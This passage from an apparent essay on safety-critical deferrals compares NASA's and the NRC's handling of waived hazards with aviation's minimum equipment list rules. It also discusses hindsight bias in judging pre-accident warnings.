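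Normalization of deviance is also only a partial explanation of the case. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while seeking the later date. The NRC may have followed its rules in good faith, but it relied partly on evidence from a company that benefited from delay.

### How the remedies fared

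After the loss of *Columbia*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, but within about two years split it into separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health. Many of the authority's engineers then reported through NASA's field centers, though still not to the managers of the programs they oversaw.

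The new arrangements were tested in June 2006. On the first flight after *Columbia*, a large piece of foam had come off the tank and missed the shuttle, and NASA had grounded the fleet again. Before the next launch, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended waiting for a redesign of other foam parts. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station, and that further delay would crowd later flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle, so they recorded their objections but did not appeal, and the flight went well.

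In 1986 a similar objection never got past middle managers. Twenty years later it reached the administrator, who had to explain publicly why he set it aside. But he was also responsible for the schedule, which he cited as a reason. The safe landing doesn't show whether his decision was right.

The shuttle's later record is also weak evidence of improvement. It flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of that would have been about two in three.

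The NRC responded by requiring more extensive inspections of reactor vessels and improving its inspectors' training. But it rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance on when to shut down a plant, and NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's findings lacked balance.

### Aviation's minimum equipment list

Airlines defer repairs every day under a much stricter system. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off, and any precautions the crew must take. Each airline adapts its list from a master list for the aircraft type, and a regulator approves it. Every item has a repair category, which determines how long the repair can be deferred. The table gives the limits in the United States, where the count starts the day after someone records the fault.

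| Category | Time allowed | Can the airline extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A limit set for the particular item | No |
| B | 3 days | Yes, with the regulator's standing permission |
| C | 10 days | Yes, with the regulator's standing permission |
| D | 120 days | No |

An airline that extends a repair deadline must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within 24 hours. European rules allow one extension for categories B, C and D, no longer than the original interval, and only if events outside the airline's control prevented the repair.

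When the time allowed for flying with a fault runs out, the aircraft can't fly until someone fixes it. NASA's action on the STS-112 foam also had a due date, but missing it did not ground the shuttle. The F-35 program could keep building aircraft while it postponed its production gate. Airlines also have much less to argue about when a fault occurs, because engineers and regulators have already decided, with no flight waiting, how long the aircraft can safely operate with it.

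The main limit of the comparison is that a minimum equipment list works for familiar faults in equipment the aircraft can do without, often because it has a backup. Nobody could have assigned a sensible repair interval to O-ring erosion in 1984, because engineers did not fully understand it. The list can also lead people to defer a symptom without finding its cause. In August 2008, mechanics in Madrid used one to clear a Spanair jet whose temperature probe had been overheating on the ground, after switching off the probe's heater. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, no alarm sounded, and 154 people died. Spanish investigators thought one faulty relay might explain both the overheating and the silent alarm, but could not confirm it.

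### Warnings and waivers without accidents

These cases are known because they ended in accidents or near-accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle had 4,222 components in its most critical categories, and that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Because about three-quarters of the critical components had waivers, knowing that a component had one would have been almost no help in predicting whether it would cause the next accident.

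Hindsight also makes the warnings that preceded a fatal accident stand out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing how an event ended makes people judge that outcome to have been more likely, usually without noticing the influence. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes the *Challenger* commission's view that managers had failed to prevent a "predictable accident". Yet the official who signed the 1983 waiver testified that people in the program had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

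Documents written before an accident are less vulnerable to hindsight bias. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life". But researchers would also have to know how many equally urgent memos engineers wrote about parts that never failed. Managers could have investigated them all if there were only a few, but with hundreds they would have needed a way to decide which to act on first.

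In the *Challenger* case, Mulloy also waived the same constraint, for the same basic reason, before six flights that landed safely. To find out how dangerous such waivers are, a researcher would have to sample them regardless of what happened next and check how many relied on past success because nobody understood the cause.
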